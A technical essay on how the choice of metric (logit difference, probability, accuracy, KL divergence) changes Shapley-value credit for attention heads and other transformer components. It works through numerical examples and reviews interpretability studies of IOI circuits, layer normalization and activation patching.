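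For the order, subtract component j's Shapley formula from component i's. The terms combine into

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. If aᵢ is larger than aⱼ, then d(S ∪ {i}) is larger than d(S ∪ {j}) for every S. A strictly increasing g keeps it that way, so every term in the sum is positive and φᵢ is larger than φⱼ.

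Accuracy satisfies only a weaker version, because the step function never decreases but is flat on either side of the threshold. A nonzero credit can become zero, as B's does in the main example, and two different credits can become equal, but credits can't change sign or reverse order.

The proof covers the order from the most positive credit to the most negative, but not rankings by absolute size. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) defines a model's most important feature as the one with the largest absolute Shapley value. Suppose three heads add 5, 3 and −2 to a starting logit difference of 2. In probability, their credits are 0.138, 0.115 and −0.135. The signed order is unchanged, but the harmful head moves from third place to second by absolute size.

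The proof that the metric preserves the order of credit also works without additivity. It is enough that replacing j with i never lowers any coalition's score and raises at least one. *Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024) studies this relation under the name "desirability". The relation depends only on how the coalitions rank, so no strictly increasing metric can change it.

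One of their examples is a legislature with two chambers and three parties. A coalition scores 2 if it can pass a bill in both chambers, 1 if it can do so only in the lower chamber, and 0 otherwise. Parties 1 and 3 together can pass a bill in both chambers, the other two pairs can pass one only in the lower chamber, and no single party can pass one in either. The Shapley values of parties 1, 2 and 3 are 0.83, 0.33 and 0.83. The scores only rank the outcomes, so passing a bill in both chambers could just as well score 10. The values would then be 4.83, 0.33 and 4.83. Although the game is far from additive, party 2 still ranks last. However, its share of the total drops from 17% to 3%.

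The SHAP documentation contains an apparent counterexample. A toy model's log-odds rise by 1 when one feature is above 0 and by 100 when another is above 1.5. For an input where both features are 0, their credits are −0.506 and −6.0 in log-odds but −0.113 and −0.027 in probability, so the order of the two features reverses. The proof assumes a single fixed replacement for each absent player, while this example averages the output over 500 rows of replacement values. Such averaging can also break the guarantee for signs, because the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point about lending models.

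*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) proposes learning an increasing transformation that makes the coalition scores as close to additive as possible. It reports that ordinary Shapley values had severely distorted ranks and signs in experiments on regression models and tree ensembles. The proof shows that if the scores were exactly additive after some increasing transformation, a curved scale could change the sizes of the credits but not their signs or order. Reversals must therefore have some further cause, such as estimation error or interactions that no change of scale removes.

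### A sign that flips when heads interact

Once the heads affect each other's logit contributions, even the sign of a credit can depend on the metric. Here is a new pair of heads, again with two possible answers:

| Working | Logit difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 | 0.269 |
| A only | 1 | 0.731 |
| B only | 8 | 0.9997 |
| A and B | 5 | 0.993 |

A raises the logit difference by 2 when B is off and lowers it by 3 when B is on, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.5. When B is off, A raises the probability of the right answer by 0.462, because it takes the model from probably wrong to probably right. When B is on, A lowers that probability by only 0.006, because the model is almost certain of the right answer with or without A. A's Shapley value in probability is therefore +0.228. Log probability and accuracy also give A positive credit, 0.497 and 0.5.

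Both signs are correct, because averaged over the two orders, A lowers the logit difference but raises the probability of the right answer. The signs can differ because A's helpful and harmful effects fall on different parts of the scale, so a curved metric can magnify one and shrink the other. A researcher can rule out a sign flip by checking that A's effect has the same direction in every coalition. For example, if A never lowers the logit difference, no increasing metric will give it negative credit.

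In this example, B gets more credit than A under both metrics. With only two players, φ_A − φ_B equals v({A}) − v({B}), and an increasing metric can't reverse the order of those two values. With three players, the difference between two players' credits is the average of two comparisons, one with the third player absent and one with it present. If the two comparisons favor different players, changing the metric can change which difference is larger, and therefore which player gets more credit.

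### Why linearity does not help

The linearity axiom lets us convert credits under d to credits under any metric of the form αd + β by multiplying each one by α. It provides no such conversion when the new metric is a curved function of d.

No formula can convert credits in logit difference into credits in probability, because the same logit-difference credits can correspond to different probability credits. If d₀ in the main example rises from −2 to 0 and nothing else changes, the credits in logit difference stay at 4 and 1, but the credits in probability change from 0.723 and 0.111 to 0.372 and 0.121.

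Breaking the curve into simpler pieces does not get around this. Suppose that a power series can express the metric:

g(d) = c₀ + c₁d + c₂d² + c₃d³ + …

Linearity allows a researcher to calculate the credits for each power of d separately and then add them up. But d² is a new game, whose score with both heads working contains a term 2ab that neither head produces alone. Its credits have to be calculated from its own coalition scores, and the same is true of d³ and every higher power. If d is exactly additive, a researcher can reconstruct all the coalition scores from d₀ and the amounts aᵢ, and then calculate the credits under any metric. This reconstruction depends on additivity, and it requires d₀ as well as the credits.

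Linearity is still useful for averaging over prompts, since a component's credit for the mean score is the mean of its credits for each prompt. Li and colleagues have reservations even about this use, based on two four-player games they constructed. They judged each order of adding the players by the total of the scores reached along the way. In each game, adding players from the highest Shapley value to the lowest gives the best possible total, but in the sum of the two games, the same rule gives the worst. They found the example by random search and report that many others exist.

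### Additive scores behind a curve

Some models really are additive before the last step. Naive Bayes classifiers treat their input variables as independent of one another within each class. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, study a version that gives each variable m a weight wₘ. With two classes, the log-odds are a constant plus the sum of one term per variable:

ℓₘ = wₘ · log[ p(xₘ | class 1) / p(xₘ | class 0) ]

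The players here are input variables instead of attention heads. In log-odds, the Shapley value of variable m is ℓₘ − μₘ, where ℓₘ is the variable's log-odds term and μₘ is the average of that term over a reference population. No other variable enters the formula. When Lemaire and Clérot compare two individuals, μₘ cancels, so the individuals' Shapley values for variable m differ by exactly the difference between their log-odds terms. The classifier applies the logistic function to turn the log-odds into a probability, and the formula no longer holds for Shapley values computed on that probability.

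Kumar and Chandran derive the Shapley credits for a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. After they rescale the features to have mean zero and coefficients of 1, the credits in log-odds are the feature values x₁ and x₂. In probability, the credit to the first feature also depends on the value of the second and on how widely both vary, and raising x₂ can raise or lower that credit. For a yes-or-no decision, the credit jumps when the log-odds cross the threshold, so two nearly identical loan applicants on either side of it can get quite different explanations. They conclude that a model has no unique Shapley explanation, since a bank might use the same model to estimate default rates or to accept and reject applications.

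Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, used an additive score behind a curve as a test case. They wanted to credit the contributors of training data for image generators, and checked their estimation method on invented games with 10 or 11 players, few enough to calculate the exact Shapley values. The simplest game is additive: x is 0.25 plus the weights of the players present, which come from a standard normal distribution. The saturating game passes this same sum through a curve that flattens out at −3 and 3:

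v = 3 · tanh(x / 3)

The most complex game adds three pairwise terms and one three-way term to x before applying the same curve.

The tanh curve is a stretched and shifted logistic curve, since 3 · tanh(x / 3) = 6σ(2x / 3) − 3. The saturating game therefore has the same form as probability in a model with two answers. The second difference shows that the coalition scores contain interactions, so the paper's description of the game as having diminishing returns "without explicit feature interactions" is true only of the sum inside the curve.

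Curvature also made Shapley values harder to estimate in these games. KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, fits an additive formula to a sample of coalition scores, weighted so that fitting all the coalitions would give the exact Shapley values. On the additive game, its relative error was about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. On the saturating game, its progress stalled, and estimators based on decision trees eventually overtook it, reaching errors of about 1% after scoring 512 coalitions. On the most complex game, KernelSHAP's error after 512 coalitions was 8.5%, compared with 1.0% for SurrogateSHAP.

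When the score is additive, each component contributes the same amount in every order, so switching on n components one at a time gives all the credits exactly in n + 1 model runs. Under a curved metric, the contributions depend on the order, so a researcher has to sample many coalitions even when the components work independently.

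## Logit difference: how close it comes to adding up

In the last two-answer examples, we assumed that each head added a fixed amount to the logit difference. No real transformer satisfies that assumption exactly, but the architecture gives reason to expect logit differences to come closer to it than probabilities or accuracies do.

### Why logits suit the residual stream

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer because the model builds its output by adding vectors in the residual stream. Apart from the final normalization, the logit difference between two tokens measures how far the stream extends in one fixed direction. A component that always writes the same vector therefore adds the same amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components write.

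Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On the IOI task, it adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from any starting point. Its effect on probability depends on the baseline. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A component would have to adjust its output to what the others had written in order to add exactly 0.2 to a probability every time, or to multiply every logit difference by 1.5. They offer this as an intuition that works well in practice and allow for exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

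They also compare the common metrics on four properties. The last one is a drawback.

| Metric | Continuous | Linear in the model's confidence | Compares the two names regardless of how likely a name is | Can improve when the model is merely damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single logit | Yes | Usually | Yes | Maybe |
| Log probability | Yes | Not near p = 1 | No | No |
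| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy, rank | No | No | No | No |

The "yes" for a single logit in the third column is hard to reconcile with their warning that this metric can pick up components that raise many logits at once, such as a head that raises the logits of all names, including "Mary". They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

### What the subtraction removes

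Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 3 for "the". Here is what two invented heads, P and Q, would each do on their own:

| Working | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.245 |
| P only (raises both names by 2) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.576 |
| Q only (lowers Mary by 1, John by 2) | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.117 |

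Head P more than doubles the probability of the right answer but contributes nothing to the logit difference. Head Q raises the logit difference but lowers the probability. An increasing metric could not reverse the sign of a head's effect like this if there were only two possible answers. With a full vocabulary, it can happen even to a single head, because the logit difference no longer determines the probability. The first two rows, for example, have the same logit difference but very different probabilities.

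The exact relation, with σ the logistic function and d the logit difference, is

p(c) = [p(c) + p(w)] · σ(d)

The bracket is the probability that the next token is either of the two names, and σ(d) is the right name's share of it.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the linearity axiom applies. A component's credit for log probability is its credit for log[p(c) + p(w)] plus its credit for log σ(d). A researcher can therefore report separately how much a head raises the combined probability of the two names and how much it favors the right one. The logit difference ignores head P. This is an advantage in a study of how GPT-2 chooses between the names, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, but it would be an omission in a study of why the model produces "Mary" at all.

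### The final normalization

The last layer normalization divides the stream by its overall size, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others. Take two heads that always write the same vectors. Let x be the extent of the final stream in the direction that favors "Mary" over "John", and y its extent at right angles to that direction. Leaving out the learned adjustment, and taking the mean as already subtracted, let the logit difference be

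d = 10 · x / √(x² + y²)

where the 10 stands for the model's fixed constants. The rest of the model supplies y = 12. Head A adds 5 to x, and head B adds 4.

| Working | x | Size of the stream | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A only | 5 | 13 | 3.85 |
| B only | 4 | 12.65 | 3.16 |
| A and B | 9 | 15 | 6 |

The interaction is −1.01, so the heads look partly redundant although neither one's output depends on the other. Their Shapley values are 3.34 and 2.66. Direct logit attribution, which keeps the stream's size fixed at 15, gives almost the same values, 3.33 and 2.67. Ablating A in the full model lowers the logit difference by only 2.84, because the stream shrinks and B's contribution grows from 2.67 to 3.16.

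Normalization can give credit to a component that favors neither name. If a third component supplied 5 of the 12 units of y, removing it from the full model would shrink the stream to 11.4 and raise the logit difference from 6 to 7.9. GPT-2 may contain neurons that work somewhat like this. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2's "confidence neurons" become inactive in versions of the model without layer normalization.

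Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula for the rescaling. Self-repair is their term for changes elsewhere in a model that make up for an ablated component. If nothing comes after the ablated head except the normalization, a logit z changes by

Δz = (S/S′ − 1) · z + (S/S′) · Δa

Here S and S′ are the sizes of the stream before and after the ablation, and Δa is the change in the head's direct contribution, measured at the original size. The same formula holds for a logit difference. For head A above, S/S′ is 1.186. The first term, which is the repair, is 1.12 and the second is −3.95, for a total of −2.84 (the terms are rounded). The repair can matter even when the ratio is close to 1. If two tokens' logits are 10 apart, a ratio of 1.02 gives a repair of 0.2 logits.

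To test how often ablation shrinks the stream, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a million tokens of ordinary text. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. The stream shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping. Only normalization could have caused this, since no attention head or MLP comes after that head.

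Their best-known figure is that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They divided the repair on each token by the head's direct effect, capped the result between 0 and 100%, and averaged over tokens. They treat the figure as a rough indication because the uncapped values were too extreme to interpret. With the cap, 30% could also mean that the repair exceeded the whole direct effect on about 30% of the tokens. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

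Baroni and colleagues removed the cause by replacing the size that each normalization divides by with a fixed number, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuning GPT-2 after each replacement. For the largest version, GPT-2 XL, this raised the average loss by only about 0.03. They then compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting a head's output from the final stream and applying the normalization again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect in the original GPT-2 small, and zero without normalization. These figures are for single logits. The error could be smaller for a logit difference, because any error that shifts all logits equally would cancel.

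### Later components depend on earlier ones

Later heads and MLPs change their outputs when an earlier component is missing, and this remains an obstacle to additivity even if the normalization is frozen or removed. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both this effect and that of normalization on the IOI task. They set the outputs of groups of name-retrieving heads to zero and compared the fall in logit difference with the total of the heads' direct contributions. The two would be equal if the logit difference were additive in the simplest sense, with every other contribution staying fixed.

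In GPT-2 XL, removing ten such heads lowered the logit difference by 0.97 less than their direct contributions. Gupta and colleagues traced this gap to three sources:

- Other components increased their net contribution, which supplied 0.51.
- Heads that normally hold down the right name's logit did so less strongly, which supplied 0.32.
- Normalization accounts for the remaining 0.14 or so.

Normalization never contributed more than 0.21, however many heads they removed, and beyond about 140 heads it slightly increased the damage. On this task, most of the departure from additivity came from components that changed their outputs. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, which comes from other models and ordinary text and has a different denominator.

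The departure also varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared the Pythia models at the point where the removed heads' direct contributions added up to 0.5. The logit difference rose by about 0.05 in Pythia-410M and fell by about 0.38 in Pythia-12B. Direct contributions therefore predicted the effect of ablation much better in the larger model, although they still overstated it by about a third.

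Two other experiments support the view that normalization is the smaller problem. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that a method for finding backup heads in GPT-2 small worked better with the normalization frozen. The method's AUC, which is 1 when every true backup head ranks above every other head, rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so the backup behavior is not a side effect of rescaling. Baroni and colleagues also tried attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation by treating the model as linear. The estimates did not improve significantly in the models without normalization, which suggests that attention and the MLPs cause most of the error.

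In view of both obstacles, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, decline to treat head contributions as a decomposition of what an ablation does. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of the symbols B and C and measured how the balance changed its preference between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful". For a set H of ablated heads, they write the new logit difference as

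y_ablated = y − Σ sᵢ + ξ

where the sum runs over the heads in H, sᵢ is head i's direct contribution, and ξ is whatever the sum fails to predict. The equation is true by definition. That ξ is small is a further assumption, in their words "not a consequence of residual-stream additivity". They therefore use the contributions only to draw up a shortlist of heads, and then ablate whole sets together to see what happens. In one arrangement of the symbols, a single head accounted for 91% of the effect. In another, twelve heads together accounted for only 66%.

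Contributions to the logit difference sometimes nearly add up. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) returned to an experiment by Wang and colleagues on the four S-inhibition heads. These heads carry two signals about the repeated name, its position in the sentence and its identity. Both signals contribute roughly linearly to the logit difference, so Mueller and colleagues could use a linear formula with one term for each. But two signals adding within a group of heads doesn't show that the heads themselves add, and Aghilar and colleagues found clear interactions between IOI heads when they used logit difference as the coalition score.

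### Choosing the wrong token

The researcher chooses the second token in a logit difference, and this choice can change the credits. Suppose a name mover head raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 and an S-inhibition head lowers the logit for "John" by 1. Their credits are 2 and 1 if the second token is "John", but 2 and 0 if it is "Bill", a name that isn't in the prompt. Mueller and colleagues accept this dependence and say that the metric defines the task. Choosing the right name over another name in the sentence is a different task from choosing it over a random name, and different heads may matter for each.

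On the IOI task, the right answer has one obvious competitor. When there are several, a researcher can subtract the average of their logits, and the difference still corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream. Other ways of handling several competitors give up some linearity. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the margin between the right answer and its strongest competitor, which can be a different token in each coalition. Suppose the logits are 3 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 1.5 for "Bill", and that one head lowers "John" by 1 while another lowers "Bill" by 1. The margin is 1 with neither head, 1.5 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 2 with both. The heads have an interaction of 0.5 even though their effects on the logits are additive.

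A similar problem arises when an answer can be worded in several ways. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, adds up the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", does the same for their four opposites, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two totals. This keeps small changes visible when one answer is very unlikely, as in the 59% of examples where the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1. However, the score is not linear in the logits. A small increase in the logit of "Yes" raises the score in proportion to that word's share of its group's total probability, and this share can change from one coalition to another.

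Papers also use "logit difference" to mean different things. In *S^3martCirc* (2026), it is the change in one token's logit between the full model and a reduced one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the logit difference on an altered prompt from the logit difference on the original prompt, and calls the result the canonical statistic for IOI-style analysis.

### When a rise is not an improvement

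The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn particularly about experiments that start from an altered prompt whose correct answer is "John". The model then strongly favors "John", so any change that damages the model indiscriminately brings the two logits closer together, which looks like progress toward "Mary".

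They advise checking each answer's logit or log probability separately. Say the logits of "Mary" and "John" start at 4 and 7, and a component's arrival lowers both to 2. The logit difference rises by 3, from −3 to 0, but the logit of "Mary" has fallen by 2. The check works for Shapley values too, because linearity gives

φᵢ(z_c − z_w) = φᵢ(z_c) − φᵢ(z_w)

In an average over orders, as in this single step, a credit of 3 might be −2 − (−5), meaning that the component lowered the right answer's logit by 2 and the wrong answer's by 5. The separate logits need a common baseline, since adding a constant to all of them does not change the model's output probabilities. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit in each run for this reason. Mean ablation on three-name prompts should also reduce the risk of crediting a component that did not help the right answer, because the fully ablated model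 is unlikely to favor "John".

Another objection is that the logit difference has no upper limit. With two possible answers, raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability of the right one only from 98.2% to 99.8%, without changing the model's top choice. In one comparison on the IOI task, *IBCircuit* (2026), a method for finding the components behind a behavior, fell behind other methods when each kept more than 90 components. Its logit difference was still around 4, and the paper argues that small differences at that level do not affect performance. The logit difference can also fall substantially and still favor the right name on average, as it did when Gupta and colleagues removed heads from GPT-2 XL.

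Heimersheim and Nanda value this sensitivity because it reveals partial contributions that never change the top answer on their own. Another reason to accept the missing limit is that a metric with a ceiling can't stay additive over an unlimited range, since its score can't keep rising by the same amount each time another helpful head is added. A researcher who wants to know whether the behavior changed can report accuracy alongside the credits.

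### What benchmarks use

Mueller and colleagues chose the logit difference for the part of their benchmark that tests methods for finding circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that carry out a task. They write that no metric is perfect and cite earlier experiments in its favor. The second token is the correct answer to an altered version of the prompt. They then score a circuit C by its faithfulness:

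f(C) = [v(C) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

The denominator of faithfulness is the efficiency sum, so if the logit difference were additive, a circuit's faithfulness would equal its components' combined share of the Shapley credit. In the normalization example, a circuit containing only head A has a faithfulness of 0.64, but head A gets 56% of the credit. The gap comes entirely from the rescaling.

The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One summary score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the other is the area between the curve and 1. Neither has a known best value in a real network, so the benchmark also includes a small model with a known, built-in circuit to check against. Later work has largely kept this approach. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition between circuit-finding methods,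 uses both summary scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also uses both, but objects that the second penalizes methods for including harmful components. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in models with up to 27 billion parameters, rescales the logit difference so that 0 means the original answer and 1 means the altered one. The rescaling is linear, so it leaves every component's share of the credit unchanged.

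The logit difference is less convenient when an answer isn't a single token. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) follows a common convention of using the logit difference for single-token answers and a difference of probabilities for other tasks. Credits from the two kinds of task are then on different scales, and the probability scale is nonlinear in the logits.

The main alternative is the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the intact model's. It doesn't require choosing a wrong token, and it counts harmful changes as well as helpful ones, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. It also has numerical problems. *Demystifying Variance* reports infinite values when rounding turned tiny probabilities into zeros. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examined the scores of 32,477 connections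 in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. At standard precision, 19.3% of the scores were negative or off by more than 10%, although the ranking was almost unaffected. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits removed these errors.

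## Probability: flat at both ends

Unlike a logit difference, which can rise without limit, the probability of the right answer must stay between 0 and 1. The same change in the logits therefore moves it less as it approaches either end. This flattening distorts the credits and can hide a harmful head almost completely.

### What one push is worth

With two possible answers, the probability of the right one is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit difference. Differentiating gives

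dp/dd = exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d))²

The wrong answer has probability 1 − p = exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)), so the slope is the product of the two probabilities:

dp/dd = p(1 − p)

The slope peaks at ¼ when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at 10% and 90%, and to about 0.01 at 1% and 99%. A component that always adds 2 to the logit difference therefore has very different effects on the probability:

| Logit difference | Probability | Gain in percentage points |
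|---|---|---|
| −7 to −5 | 0.1% to 0.7% | 0.6 |
| −5 to −3 | 0.7% to 4.7% | 4.1 |
| −3 to −1 | 4.7% to 26.9% | 22.2 |
| −1 to 1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 73.1% to 95.3% | 22.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 95.3% to 99.3% | 4.1 |
| 5 to 7 | 99.3% to 99.9% | 0.6 |

With a full vocabulary, the slope of the right token c's probability with respect to its own logit is still p(1 − p). With respect to the logit of a wrong token w, the slope is −p(c)p(w), which is tiny if w is already unlikely. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small averaged a probability of 49% for the right name and a logit difference of 3.56. If both figures came from a single prompt, the wrong name would have a probability of about 1.4%. A small rise in the right name's logit would then add about 37 times as much probability as an equally small fall in the wrong name's logit, although both would change the logit difference by the same amount.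 A head that lowers the wrong name's logit can therefore get very little credit when the metric is probability.

### Two heads that each add 2

Suppose that two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, whatever the other one does. Only the starting point varies:

| Starting logit difference | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction | Credit to each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
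| −5 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.269 | +0.181 | 0.131 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.381 |
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.993 | −0.181 | 0.131 |

A researcher who saw only the probabilities would report synergy in the first case, independence in the second and redundancy in the third, even though the heads are the same in all three. The cases differ in how well the model does without those heads, which depends on the prompt and the ablation method.

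For two helpful heads with additive effects, the sign of the interaction depends on the midpoint between the fully ablated and full logit differences. The interaction is positive if the midpoint is below zero and negative if it is above. If the midpoint is zero, the interaction is zero because the logistic curve is symmetric about d = 0. This is why the earlier heads A and B, which add 4 and 1, showed no interaction from a start of −2.5. Two heads could therefore appear to cooperate on hard prompts and duplicate each other on easy ones without changing what they do.

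Each head gets a credit of 0.131 whether the starting point is −5 or +1, so credit alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Starting from −5, a head adds 0.041 when it comes first and 0.222 when it comes second, and starting from +1 these values are reversed. Removing one head from the full model lowers the probability by 22 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second.

### Averaging across the whole curve

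With more components, a single Shapley value averages over steep and flat parts of the curve. For example, if five heads each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −5, the difference is +5 with all five working. Each head raises the probability by 4.1 points when none of the other four are working, 22.2 with one, 46.2 with two, 22.2 with three and 4.1 with all four. The Shapley value weights these five cases equally, which gives each head 19.7 points. Almost half of that comes from the case with two others working, and 8% comes from the cases with none or all four.

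On an easier prompt, the same heads might raise the log-odds from −1 to +9. Each head gets 14.6 percentage points of credit, and 63% of this comes from its effect when the other four are all ablated. Removing one head from the intact model would lower the probability by less than 0.1 point. The Shapley formula still weights every coalition size equally, but most of the credit now comes from effects in a heavily damaged model.

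Interactions can also cancel. For two of the five heads that start from −5, the interaction is +0.181 when none of the other three works, +0.241 with one, −0.241 with two and −0.181 with all three. The Shapley interaction index, a common summary, averages a pair's interaction over coalitions of the other players, giving each coalition size equal weight, so here it is exactly zero. Zero is correct for these heads, but starting from −3 or −7 would give the same pair a nonzero index.

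### An early comparison on real models

Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) is an early systematic comparison of probability and logit difference, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It uses activation patching, which means running the model on a clean prompt and storing its activations, then running it on a corrupted prompt while restoring one stored activation, and measuring how far the original answer recovers.

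Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact mainly while processing the last token of the fact's subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at one token position at a time. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided this sum by the corresponding total for the middle subject tokens.

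| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompt in the pair | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the corruption comes from a paired prompt, the last subject token matters much more than the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more by logit difference. With noise, which position matters more depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda also found that the last token stood out more by probability than by logit difference when they changed the number of layers restored, and when they tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

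The slope is a likely explanation, although they did not test it. GPT-2 XL's average logit difference on the clean prompts was 6.85. Each prompt in a pair served as both the clean and the corrupted one, so the average for the original answer in the corrupted runs was −6.85. If only two answers were possible, a patch that added 6 to that average would raise the original answer's probability by 30 percentage points, while one that added 2 would raise it by 0.7 points. The first patch's effect would be 3 times the second's in logit difference but about 44 times in probability.

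Using probability may have similarly inflated another of their results. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. Independent layers can produce such an excess at the bottom of the probability curve. But the joint effect typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across metrics and kinds of corruption, so the use of probability is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

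### A floor under harmful heads

For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They restored each of GPT-2 small's heads in turn on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over heads. They detected both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, with logit difference, but only 10.7 with probability.

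The average effect on probability was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so a head counted as harmful only if it scored below −0.027, two standard deviations below the average. But "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and missed the threshold.

This test is much harder for harmful heads to pass than for helpful ones. If the averages came from a single prompt, a harmful head would have to lower the probability from 0.03 to 0.003, a fall of 2.3 in log-odds, while a helpful head would only have to raise it from 0.03 to 0.063, a rise of 0.8.

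Noise left "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, and both negative heads were detected. Head 0.10 also appeared harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal behavior.

Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005. The logit difference still revealed both negative name movers, but probability revealed neither. Mean ablation on three-name prompts can also push the probability so low that it has little room to fall, since a fully ablated model has little information favoring "Mary" over any other name.

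The floor is not the only reason that probability gives shorter lists. Here are the detections when the corruption replaced words instead of adding noise:

| Task | What changed in the prompt | Detected by logit difference | Detected by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Second "John" became "Mary" | 7 heads | 6 heads |
| IOI | First "John" and "Mary" became random names | 5 heads | 1 head |
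| Choosing a later year | Starting year became 01 | 5 heads | 3 heads |
| Completing Python documentation | Name of the right argument became a random word | 7 head-and-position pairs | 2 pairs |

In every row, the logit difference detected everything that probability did. In the second row, probability missed two of the three name movers and both negative heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such results as overly sharp, because probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses the rest. The KL divergence only partly fixed this, since in the second row it detected the three name movers but neither negative head.

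Dividing by the probability to get around the floor creates a different distortion. Near zero, the probability is roughly proportional to exp(d), where d is the logit difference, so adding 2 to d produces a relative rise of about 6.4, and adding 4 produces one of about 54. Zhang and Nanda tried a relative measure on arithmetic in GPT-J and got extremely pronounced peaks, which they traced to tiny denominators. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) divides the fall in an answer's probability by the probability that remains after patching. This measure has no upper limit, so the paper plots it on a logarithmic scale.

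Zhang and Nanda generally advise against probability because it can miss harmful components. Their preference for the logit difference has since become common practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes recovery of the logit difference as standard and cites them for it.

### From single patches to Shapley values

The floor should matter less for Shapley values. Restoring one head in a corrupted run corresponds roughly to adding it to the empty coalition. With 144 heads as players, that step has less than 1% of the weight in a head's Shapley value. In many other coalitions the right answer is likely, so adding a harmful head can lower its probability.

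Suppose five heads each add 2, a sixth subtracts 2, and the starting logit difference is −4. On its own, the harmful head lowers the probability by only 0.016. When two or three of the helpful heads are working, it lowers the probability by 0.381. Its Shapley value is −0.166, about ten times its effect alone. Each helpful head gets +0.226, so the harmful head still looks weaker than the others, although all six change the logit difference by 2.

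There is also an exact limit. A component can't lower any coalition's probability by more than that probability, so

φᵢ ≥ −(average of v(S) over coalitions S without i)

with the Shapley weights used for the average. In the six-head example the limit is −0.583, compared with −0.018 for the harmful head alone. The limit becomes tight again if the model needs nearly all its components. If the right answer stays at or below 3% until nine tenths of the heads are working, the smaller coalitions have about 90% of the weight but can contribute at most 0.027 to the size of a harmful head's credit.

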